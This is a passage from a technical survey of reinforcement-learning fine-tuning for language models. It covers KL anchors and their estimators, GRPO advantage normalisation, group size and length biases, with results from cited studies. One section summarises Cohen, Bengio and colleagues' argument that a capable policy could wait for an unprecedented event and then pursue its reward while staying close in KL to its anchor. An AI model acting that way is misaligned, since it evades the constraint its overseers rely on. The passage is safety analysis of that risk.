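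A separate test suggests why. The researchers drew several responses per puzzle and used either the reward model or the checker to pick one. On familiar puzzles with five responses, the reward model's picks were right 60% of the time and the checker's 61.9%. On unfamiliar puzzles with 20 responses, the figures were 12.7% and 26.9%. The evidence comes from one artificial task and a very small model that could already solve many of the puzzles, but the comparison isolates the reward source unusually well. It supports loosening the anchor when the reward is a reliable check.

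Another option is to update the reward model during training. Ziegler and colleagues refitted theirs 19 times, using new human comparisons collected as the policy trained. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a fixed reward model 71% of the time. On a style task that needed little data, the two policies did equally well. This approach is attractive when the target behaviour is far from the starting model, because the original comparisons will contain few examples of it, but it requires people to keep labelling during the run.

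### How far the protection goes

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a KL anchor may fail to contain a very capable policy even when the divergence is small. The reference model is less trustworthy than the people it learns to imitate. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but the reference model gives it a 1% probability because nothing in its training data rules it out. A policy identical to the reference model would have zero KL divergence from that model but infinite KL divergence from the person.

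Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that people will pursue the reward. If describing this switch takes Δ extra bits, the variant has at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. Past data cannot lower this ratio, because both have made the same predictions so far. If a policy waits for the event and then pursues the reward, its KL divergence from the imitator is therefore bounded by a multiple of Δ, however much human behaviour the imitator has learned from.

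More data makes the simplest unprecedented event more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Replacing KL divergence with total variation, another common measure of distance, would make the problem worse. They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, which has good theoretical guarantees but no practical implementation yet.

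The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because they are not ideal Bayesian imitators. To test whether the argument has practical force, Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the language model Mixtral-8x7B, with its base version as the anchor. The base model still gave some probability to simple behaviours, and the trained policy exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and considered the systems of the time too weak to show the failure fully. The underlying point already follows from the least-KL formula, under which a policy needs at most 6.9 nats of KL divergence to adopt an undesirable behaviour with a starting probability of one in a thousand.

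Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that an anchor limits how far the policy can optimise a flawed reward without correcting the reward itself, and so also holds back real improvements. They prefer to change the reward. They assume that the learned rewards for a prompt may be wrong by up to a set total amount, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best alternative. In practice, this adds a bonus to the reward in GRPO-style training.

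The method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more conventional robust method, which maximises the worst-case reward itself, reached only 0.79. As in the 2022 experiments, the gold standard was another reward model, so these scores do not measure what people would prefer. Still, they are some evidence that correcting the reward can achieve more than restraining the policy.

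### What a vanishing β selects

A very small β is attractive when the reward is a reliable check. But if β is exactly zero, every policy that always succeeds gets the same score under a 0/1 reward, whether it repeats one correct answer or gives many different ones.

Dymetman shows that any positive β breaks this tie. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference model with all failures removed and the probabilities of the successes scaled up to sum to one. Like the lowest-divergence policies described earlier, the filtered model keeps the successful responses in their original proportions, so a tiny KL penalty favours variety in the ideal case.

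A real network often cannot represent the filtered model exactly, so a small β can have the opposite effect. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible responses, three of them correct. One policy succeeds 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in the reference model's proportions. Another succeeds 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its attempts. In this example, the narrow policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064, because its five-point gain in success then outweighs the penalty for its extra divergence.

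The filtered model would beat both candidates, but if the network cannot reach it, lowering β pushes training towards whichever policy makes the fewest errors, even if that policy's outputs vary little. Dymetman offers this as an explanation for the loss of variety that several groups have observed after training on 0/1 rewards. The argument rests on a general analysis and toy examples, and it is still unclear how much of the loss it explains in large models.

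### Estimating the penalty from samples

All of this assumes that the code penalises the KL divergence correctly, which many implementations do not. Computing the divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from sampled tokens. Write u for the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. The two usual estimators are

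$$k_1=-\ln u,\qquad k_3=u-1-\ln u$$

Both average to the KL divergence over the policy's own samples, because u averages to 1. The k3 estimator is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples. A third estimator, k2, is half the square of ln u. Its average differs slightly from the KL divergence, but it has useful properties.

PPO-based RLHF puts the k1 estimate of the KL divergence in the reward, while GRPO puts the k3 estimate in the loss, so GRPO's code differentiates the estimate with respect to the policy's parameters. This causes a problem because the policy affects the divergence partly by determining which tokens the code samples, and differentiating an estimate on tokens already sampled ignores this effect.

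For a single token, the correct gradient is the average of ln(π/π_ref) × ∇ln π. Putting k1 in the reward produces exactly that. Putting k1 in the loss produces the average of ∇ln π, which is zero, so the penalty adds noise and nothing else. Putting k3 in the loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(1-u)\,\nabla\ln\pi\big]=-\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)=\nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

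The 1 contributes nothing on average, and u turns an average over the policy's tokens into an average over the reference model's. GRPO's penalty therefore follows the gradient of the KL divergence with the policy and reference model swapped, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* points out and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives. In longer responses the match is only partial, because the preceding tokens still come from the policy.

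The direction makes a large difference for rare behaviour. The opposite divergence averages over what the reference model does, so it barely registers that something the reference model hardly ever did has become common. With this penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a 0/1 reward, a β below 1 and a very small p0, the success rate works out at about 1 − β, however rare the behaviour was. The table compares the best success rates under the two penalties for a behaviour that depends on a single token.

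| p0 | β | KL(π‖π_ref), the intended penalty | KL(π_ref‖π), the direction k3 follows in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 96% | 90% |
| One in 10 billion | 0.2 | Practically 0% | 80% |
| One in 10 billion | 0.1 | 0.0002% | 90% |
| One in 10 billion | 0.04 | 88% | 96% |

GRPO's usual penalty is therefore even less likely than the intended one to rule out a rare behaviour. It also pulls back more weakly on a sampled token that has become much more likely than under the reference model. Once a token has gone from 0.1% to 90%, the correct gradient multiplies ∇ln π by ln 900, or 6.8, while k3 in the loss multiplies it by 0.999. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, note that the k3 factor can never exceed 1, however much more likely the token becomes. If instead a token has become 900 times *less* likely than under the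 reference model, the correct factor is −6.8 and the k3 factor is −899. The policy rarely samples such a token, but one occurrence can produce a very large update. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports gradient spikes with k3 and steady training with k2, though in diffusion models, which generate text by a different process.

### What happens in training runs

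Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, using fresh samples for every update so that stale data could not affect the comparison. The average effects in this table are for a single token.

| Penalty | What the update lowers, on average | Training in the runs of Shah and colleagues |
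|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) minus KL(π_ref‖π) | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | KL(π_ref‖π) | Stable |

The formula for k3 would explain the collapse when it is used in the reward. k3 is positive whenever a token's probability has changed, so the penalty also falls on sampled tokens that have become less likely than under the reference model, and makes them less likely still. Using k1 in the reward was the only combination with a correct gradient, and it also produced the best models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

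With k1 in the loss, Qwen became unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1, and Llama at every value tested except 0.1. In a smaller experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between k1 in the loss and no penalty. Both results are consistent with a penalty that adds only noise, which may or may not be large enough to disrupt a run. Liu and colleagues also found that, at β = 0.5, k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3 in the loss did, with steadier rewards. When the samples are fresh, k2 in the loss has the same average gradient as k1 in the reward.

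A further error appears after the first step on a batch, when the current policy no longer matches the sampling policy. The reward part of GRPO's objective corrects for this with the ratio ρ, but the KL part does not. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, multiply k3 by this ratio. This also corrects the direction of the penalty for each token, because even on a fresh batch, where the ratio equals 1, the ratio's derivative supplies the part of the gradient that differentiating k3 alone leaves out.

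Their full method scored up to six percentage points higher than DAPO on AIME problems, but it also changed the clipping and renewed the reference model, so the gain cannot be credited to the ratio alone. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) suggests a different fix, which is to report the value of k3 but use the gradient of k2. This works for fresh samples but still needs a correction for older ones.

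### Penalties that grow with length

The placement of the KL penalty also affects response length. When the penalty is part of the reward, as in PPO, each additional token on which the model differs from the reference model lowers the response's total reward. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* argues that this may discourage long responses and so keep a model from learning to reason at length.

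The effect can be large even at a low β. If the policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token, extending a response from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens adds 400 nats. At β = 0.001, this subtracts 0.4 from the reward, which is substantial when a correct answer scores 1. GRPO avoids this pressure because the KL term in its loss adjusts the probabilities at each position separately and ignores how a token affects later penalties. For the same reason, it does not discourage an early choice that leads to a lot of drift later.

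Both ways of applying the KL penalty have a drawback when the behaviour requires long responses. Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient for the whole response but penalises length, while a per-token loss avoids the length penalty but no longer optimises the stated objective. With k1 in the reward, lowering β reduces the length penalty but also weakens protection against a faulty reward.

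### Adjusting β during training

In the runs where Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a chosen KL divergence, they computed the relative error after each batch, limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and updated β:

$$e_t=\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t-\text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

If the policy has drifted further than the target, β rises by up to 2% per update, and if it has drifted less, β falls. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, so a policy that moves quickly can get well past the target before the penalty is strong enough to restrain it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run in which this seems to have happened. The policy moved far from its starting point, the KL term grew until it outweighed the reward, and the reward began to fall halfway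 through training.

A target is also easier to interpret than β as a limit on rare behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats in one experiment, which is enough for 90% success in the running example. For a behaviour that starts at one in ten billion, the same target allows a success rate of at most about 38%, even if training finds the behaviour and uses no divergence on anything else. According to Lambert, most projects that still use a KL penalty have gone back to a small fixed β.

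## Computing advantages within a group of attempts

The KL anchor only penalises divergence from the reference policy, so the signal that reinforces a rare success has to come from the advantages. GRPO computes these by comparing the rewards within one group.

### One update by hand

Suppose the model in the running example makes 16 attempts at a prompt and one succeeds. The rewards are a single 1 and fifteen 0s, so their mean is 1/16, or 0.0625, and their standard deviation is

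$$\sigma=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{16}\cdot\tfrac{15}{16}}=\frac{\sqrt{15}}{16}\approx 0.242$$

The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, which is exactly √15, or about 3.87. Each failure gets −0.0625/0.242, which is −1/√15, or about −0.26. (Some code divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the variance. The standard deviation is then 0.25 and the advantages are 3.75 and −0.25. *SPPO* (2026) notes that the two conventions agree in large groups.)

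GRPO multiplies each advantage by ∇ln π(y), the direction in parameter space that makes that response more likely, and averages over the group. For now, we assume that all responses have the same length and that the trainer makes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. Because the fifteen failures share one advantage, the update simplifies to the direction for the success minus the average direction for the failures, all multiplied by 0.242.

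The number 0.242 is the standard deviation again. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that this holds for any group with 0/1 rewards. If k of the G attempts succeed, the update is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla\ln\pi(y_i)=\sigma\,\big(\bar g_+-\bar g_-\big),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where ḡ₊ and ḡ₋ are the average directions for the successes and the failures. Subtracting the mean alone would give a multiplier of σ², and dividing by σ leaves σ.

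Suppose the model has one adjustable parameter, the log-odds of success on this prompt. The difference in brackets is then exactly 1. With a learning rate of 1, the update raises the log-odds by 0.242 and the success rate from 0.1% to about 0.127%. Even at the new rate, only about 2% of groups contain a success, so it takes about 50 groups on average to get the next success.

### What normalising does for stability

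The advantages in a group sum to zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, and whatever the responses have in common cancels out. If all 16 attempts open with the same sentence, the success pushes that sentence's probability up as much as the failures together push it down (again assuming equal lengths).

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the update independent of the reward's scale, so a reward of 100 for success produces the same advantages as a reward of 1. It also makes the multiplier vary less between groups. With 16 attempts and 0/1 rewards, the multiplier σ ranges from 0.242, for one success or one failure, to 0.5 for an even split. Without the division, the multiplier would be σ², which ranges from 0.059 to 0.25. The division therefore makes a single learning rate suitable for a wider range of prompts.

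The group mean also adjusts as the policy changes. If training raises the success rate on a prompt from 10% to 40%, the next group's mean will be around 40%, because its responses are sampled from the current policy. A critic would first have to learn the new value from data. But the mean of 16 attempts is a noisy estimate.

These benefits are less dependable when rewards can be fractions. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to recommend films, books and music in answer to requests on Reddit. One version of the reward for a title was the share of human responders who had named it. Suppose one list in a group of eight includes a title that one of 40 people named, and the other lists score zero. The reward is only 0.025, but dividing by the group's small standard deviation gives an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, the same as for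 a title that all 40 people named. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally with the same kind of reward and a control on list length, so the divergence is a worst case. The problem cannot arise with 0/1 rewards, because the smallest possible σ in a mixed group depends only on the group size.

A lone success is a problem even with 0/1 rewards. In a group of 16, it gets an advantage of 3.87, which is 15 times the size of each failure's. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a high-variance spike. A lucky guess gets the same advantage as a correct solution, and when successes are rare, there are few others to average it out.

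### The objective behind the division

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what GRPO maximises. Let p be the policy's current success rate on a prompt. In a very large group the mean reward is practically p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r(y)-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\right]=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

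This follows from two facts. The average of r∇ln π is ∇p, the gradient of the success rate, and the average of ∇ln π is zero, so the baseline drops out. The last step is to find a function of p whose derivative is 1/√(p(1 − p)):

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p}=2\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

So with large groups, GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts, while a method that only subtracts the mean performs it on the average of p. Davis and Recht (2025) give this derivation in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) reach the same result in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* and note that statisticians have long used this arcsine function to stabilise the variance of a proportion.

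GRPO multiplies the plain gradient of the success rate by 1/√(p(1 − p)), a factor called the *gain*. The gain is 2 at p = 0.5, 4.6 at p = 0.05 and 31.6 at p = 0.001. It is symmetric around p = 0.5, so a prompt that the model solves 99.9% of the time also has a gain of 31.6.

It is an open question whether this is a good objective. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it to the success rate itself. Both are highest when the model always succeeds, so a sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum would reach the same success rate with either. They compare the choice to that between two standard losses in classification, where the better one depends on the task. For rare behaviour, though, the path to the optimum matters a great deal, because a run with a limited budget may never get there.

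### What small groups change

A group of 16 cannot produce a gain of 31.6, which would be a large boost for the running example. The lowest success rate a group can record while still providing a training signal is 1/G, so GRPO computes the advantage of a lone success as if the success rate were 1/16, however rare success really is.

The size of the boost follows from the worked update. When p is far below 1/G, a group contains one success with probability of about Gp and almost never contains two. A group with one success has a multiplier of √(G − 1)/G. The average update is therefore about

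$$Gp\cdot\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G}\,\big(g_+-g_-\big)=\sqrt{G-1}\;p\,\big(g_+-g_-\big)\approx\sqrt{G-1}\;\nabla p$$

where g₊ and g₋ are now averages over all possible successes and failures. The last step uses ∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋). So the gain levels off at √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for a group of 16. The exact gain at any success rate is the average of σ over possible groups, divided by p(1 − p):

$$\text{gain}(p)=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\,\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

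| p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | Very large G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.27 | 4.34 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 | 2.61 | 3.73 | 6.74 | 10.1 |
| 0.001 | 2.64 | 3.86 | 7.80 | 31.6 |

With a group of eight, GRPO's gain is nearly the same at a success rate of 5% as at 0.1%. With a group of two, the gain is exactly 1 at every success rate, so GRPO no longer optimises the arcsine objective.

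The gain also multiplies a gradient that is tiny when successes are rare. In the one-parameter model, if the trainer only subtracts the mean, a prompt with p = 0.5 gets an average update 250 times as large as one with p = 0.001. Dividing by the standard deviation roughly halves this ratio, to about 125, at an ordinary group size of 16. For very large groups, it reduces the ratio to 16.

Bay and Yearick find a similarly modest effect on realistic data. They used Big-Math, which contains 215,608 mathematics problems and Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. Without the division, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total update. The division raises this share to 24.7% for very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, it raised the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

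In that simulation, each of 6,000 prompts had its own one-parameter policy. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average success rate of 0.99 with division by σ and 0.88 without it. Some of this difference may come from step size alone, since σ is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. The prompts also shared no parameters, whereas in a language model, learning on one problem can improve or worsen performance on another.

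A trainer who wants to favour rare successes more strongly can divide by the variance instead of the standard deviation. Davis and Recht show that this approximately maximises the log-odds of success. A lone success among 16 attempts then gets an advantage of 16, and the limiting gain rises from √(G − 1) to G. The drawback is an even larger spike when the lone success is a fluke.

*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) trained three models with two group sizes each and found roughly the same average reward curve for both sizes, which suggests that group size mainly affects noise. The runs used GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, where successes were probably common, and in that range the table predicts nearly equal gains for different group sizes. At p = 0.001 it predicts a threefold difference between groups of 8 and 64, so the finding should not guide the choice of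 group size for rare behaviour.

### How normalising weakens the anchor

GRPO divides the rewards by σ but leaves the KL penalty as it is. For a large group, the average update is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sigma}-\beta\,\nabla\text{KL}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\nabla p-\beta\sigma\,\nabla\text{KL}\Big)$$

Relative to the raw reward, the anchor's strength is therefore βσ instead of β. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, call βσ the effective regularisation constant. For groups of ordinary size, the anchor's strength is β divided by the gain.

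In the running example, with β = 0.04 and groups of 16, the effective β is 0.04/3.86, or about 0.010. It rises to 0.021 when the policy succeeds half the time, then falls to about 0.011 at a success rate of 99%. The anchor is weakest relative to the reward when either successes or failures are rare.

The change is large enough to affect the final success rate. For a behaviour that depends on a single token, GRPO's usual KL estimator allowed a success rate of about 1 − β with unnormalised rewards, or 80% at β = 0.2. With normalised rewards, Vojnovic and Yun find the same rate for groups of two and about 1/(1 + β²), or 96% at the same β, for very large groups. The gain formula gives about 94% for groups of 16.

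All of this depends on adding the penalty after computing the advantages. If the trainer subtracts the KL penalty from each reward and then normalises, the penalty affects the group's mean and standard deviation. In a group of 16 failures, the rewards now differ slightly because some responses have drifted further from the reference model than others. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these differences into full-sized advantages. A smaller β doesn't help, since it shrinks the differences and the standard deviation equally. The update then pushes the policy strongly back towards the reference model, even though the group contained no information about success.

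*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proves that this arrangement maximises a different objective whenever the KL penalty varies within the group, and reports that training collapsed with it. The good results for k1 in the reward in the previous section may therefore not carry over to a trainer that normalises afterwards. The paper's method computes advantages from the task reward alone, then adds a penalty at each token for the drift from that token onwards.

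### Silent groups and the choice of group size

When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the advantage formula gives 0/0. Vojnovic and Yun define the advantage as zero here, and most code gets the same result by adding a small constant to the denominator. The KL penalty does not depend on the rewards, so it is the only term that still contributes to the update from such a group.

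In the running example, 98.4% of groups are silent, but the reward still outweighs the anchor for a behaviour that depends on one token. With GRPO's usual penalty and β = 0.04, the anchor's average pull on the log-odds is 0.04 × (p − p0). The average push from the reward, which comes from the other 1.6% of groups, is about 3.86p, or roughly 100 times as strong. The main drawback of silent groups is wasted computation. If successes stop appearing altogether, only the pull remains, and it gradually reverses whatever the policy has learned.

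A group that is not silent is informative. The probability of this is one minus the silent-group probability given earlier:

$$P_{\text{informative}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

Pu and colleagues call this the signal coverage and recommend choosing the group size from it. At p = 0.05, coverage is 34% for a group of 8 and 81% for a group of 32. When p is small, the p^G term is negligible, and reaching a coverage of τ requires

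$$G\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

In the running example, a group of 16 has a coverage of 1.6%, and reaching 80% coverage takes about 1,600 attempts. Using the formula requires an estimate of p from a pilot. If the pilot finds no successes, it gives only an upper bound on p, and therefore only a lower bound on the group size.

A larger group is more likely to contain a success, but the average number of successes per attempt stays the same. One group of 1,600 attempts and 100 groups of 16 both produce 1.6 successes in total on average, with about an 80% chance of at least one. With the same learning rate, the single large group produces an average update about seven times as large, because its gain under the exact formula is about 27 instead of 3.86. It also compares each success with many more failures. But if there are plenty of prompts with similar success rates, spreading the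 attempts over them finds as many successes and gives more variety.

Large groups are more useful when tasks are scarce. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent writes and runs code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. Earlier projects had used groups of at most eight, and some had dropped the hardest tasks as harmful. Pu and colleagues kept those tasks and used larger groups. Their model completed 86.9% of the standard test tasks, more than 50 percentage points above the starting model, and led the public leaderboard in February 2026. This shows that tasks which seem harmful in small groups can be useful in larger ones, but group size accounts for only part of the gain, because the recipe also included a light KL anchor, fresh samples for every update and a larger interaction budget at test time.

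Silent groups are common even on ordinary training data. For Big-Math and Llama-3.1-8B, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of 8 would be silent, and 17% of groups of 64. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and passed all 64 on another 7.2%. They treat these 11.2% as silent at every group size, but 64 failures only show that the success rate is below about 4.6%. Some of the problems the model always failed would yield successes in larger groups.

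The coverage formula measures how often a group produces any learning signal. The gain sets a more demanding standard, measuring how closely the group's average update matches that of a very large group. Bay and Yearick find that reaching 95% of the large-group update takes 11 attempts at p = 0.5 and 69 at p = 0.05. The same calculation gives roughly 3,400 for the running example. When a group would have to be that large, it usually makes more sense to raise p first, as Prakash and Buvanesh did with easier puzzles.

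### Length and difficulty biases

The worked update assumed responses of equal length, but in practice lengths vary, and the original GRPO objective divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this creates a length bias. If two failures both have an advantage of −0.26, each token in a 5,000-token failure gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in a 500-token failure gets. Training therefore favours long responses among the wrong ones and short responses among the correct ones, because each token in a short correct response gets a larger share of the positive advantage.

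This is especially a problem when the rare behaviour requires long responses. Suppose one success has 2,000 tokens, fifteen failures have 1,000 each, and all 16 begin with the same sentence. If the responses were equally long, their contributions to the update on that sentence would cancel. Here the success contributes 3.87/2,000 per token and the failures together contribute −3.87/1,000, so the update makes the sentence less likely, although it did not distinguish success from failure.

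The second bias Liu and colleagues identify is the *difficulty bias*, the extra weight that dividing by σ gives to very hard and very easy prompts. Their method, *Dr. GRPO* (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. It subtracts the mean reward and divides the summed loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, length levelled off and wrong answers were much shorter, with similar accuracy. Growing response length is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning to reason at greater length. They also found the same bias, caused by dividing by response length, in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined.

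The experiment removed both divisions at once, and its clearest effect was on length, so it gives little evidence about the difficulty bias. Someone training a rare behaviour may want extra weight on hard prompts, and the finite-group gain shows that they get less of it than the word "bias" suggests. Dropping the division by the standard deviation also makes the updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantage of a lone success shrinks by a factor of nearly 3 in a group of 8, and by up to about 10 in groups of 64 to 128. Comparing runs with and without this division at the same learning rate therefore changes the effective step size as well as the weighting of prompts.

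Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a clearer error when the outcome being predicted is itself random. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that the division makes models overconfident when they learn to state probabilities. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, and a group has two responses, one predicting 90% and the other 99%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The 99% prediction scores 0.10 higher when the event happens and 2.30 lower when it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.14 lower. Normalising turns the higher reward into an advantage of +1 and the lower into −1, however large the gap, so the overconfident prediction now has an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.1, or +0.8. Without the division, the advantages stay approximately correct.

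### Underestimated advantages on hard prompts

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines groups that contain both successes and failures. On a prompt with a success rate below 50%, these groups have a higher average reward than the policy's true average, because the groups with no successes are excluded. The baseline is therefore too high and the advantages are too low on average. On easy prompts, the baseline is too low and the advantages are too high on average. When the success rate p is below 1/G, where G is the group size, every advantage computed from these groups is too low, since their mean reward is at least 1/G.

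In the running example, the true baseline is 0.001, but a group with one success gives a baseline of 0.0625. Before dividing by σ, the success has an advantage of 0.9375 instead of 0.999, a small error, but each failure has an advantage of −0.0625 instead of −0.001, which is 62 times too strong. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not fix this, because that is also computed from the unrepresentative group. The success's advantage becomes 3.87, whereas the true mean and standard deviation would give 31.6.

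The excess penalty in informative groups is less serious than it sounds. Yang and colleagues also state that the mean-centred advantages are unbiased on average if silent groups are counted. Silent groups contribute zero where the true advantages would be slightly negative, which offsets the excess penalty. A batch that includes them therefore has the right average update, apart from a factor of (G − 1)/G that arises because each response is included in its own baseline. Discarding silent groups and drawing new prompts at random also leaves the balance between prompts unchanged, because hard prompts enter the batch less often, exactly in proportion to their coverage.

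Yang and colleagues propose a correction that keeps a running estimate of the model's ability across batches and uses it to reweight the advantages, giving hard prompts more weight. The correction improved results for GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. This is evidence that extra weight on hard prompts can help, but weaker evidence that the bias had been holding training back, because a trainer could choose the same weights just to favour hard prompts.

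### How much the group baseline contributes

GRPO is well regarded partly because of its group baseline, so it matters how much worse a critic would do. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares PPO and GRPO on MATH, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token.

The result depended on λ, a PPO setting that controls how far the advantage relies on the critic's predictions. PPO usually computes the advantage of the token at position t as

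$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\big(r_{t+l}+V_{t+l+1}-V_{t+l}\big)$$

where r is the reward at each position and V is the critic's prediction of the reward still to come. (This leaves out discounting, which language-model training rarely uses.) If the only reward R comes at the end, its weight for a token 100 positions earlier is λ¹⁰⁰. At λ = 0.95 that is 0.6%, so almost all of the learning signal for early tokens comes from the critic. At λ = 1 the critic's later predictions cancel out, leaving A_t = R − V_t. The critic is then only a baseline.

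PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source PPO code, but came close to it with λ = 1. The supplement suggests that critics struggle to predict the final reward from a partial response in long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. PPO depends heavily on the critic's predictions at λ = 0.95, while at λ = 1 it uses the actual result, as GRPO does.

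So most of GRPO's lead over default PPO on this task seems to have come from using the final reward directly, and little from the group baseline. The baseline is still practical because it needs no second network and no tuning of λ. The comparison used one model on one benchmark and did not cover rare behaviour, but the arithmetic for the running example also suggests that the choice of baseline matters little. Before any scaling, a perfect critic would give a success an advantage of 0.999, and a group of 16 gives it 0.9375.

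## Choosing the anchor: fixed, moving, reshaped or none

The choice of baseline matters little for rare behaviour, but the choice of anchor can be important. Some published recipes keep one reference model for the whole run, as RLHF usually does. Others periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy, or change the penalty so that it applies only to some kinds of drift. Many reasoning and agent projects now set the KL coefficient β to zero, which removes the anchor and saves the memory and compute that a reference model needs.

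All of these options have worked in some settings, but few teams have trained the same model with and without an anchor, and their results conflict.

### A fixed anchor on a small pool of tasks

The clearest evidence for a fixed anchor comes from CANOPY, the recipe that Pu and colleagues used for their AppWorld agent. AppWorld has only 90 training tasks. Training ran for 90 steps, and the policy attempted every task 32 times in each step, for a total of 2,880 attempts per task. An attempt earned 1 if it passed all the task's tests and 0 otherwise. The reference was the starting model, Qwen3-14B, and β was only 0.0001.

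Pu and colleagues then repeated the run without the KL term. The two runs learned almost identically for the first half, but after about step 70 the unanchored run went into *entropy collapse*, in which the policy put nearly all its probability on a few options and its attempts hardly differed. Its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over next tokens, ended at 0.038, against 0.217 with the anchor. The final score on the standard test tasks was 72.5% without the anchor and 79.5% with it. The unanchored run also became numerically unstable, with its gradient reaching a size of 47,000, against about 0.01 in the anchored run.

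The other variants help to put that seven-point difference in proportion:

| Change to the recipe | Final entropy | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.217 | 79.5% |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | 0.194 | 77.7% |
| Loss averaged within each response first | 0.140 | 74.1% |
| Hardest tasks left out | 0.093 | 73.5% |
| No KL anchor | 0.038 | 72.5% |
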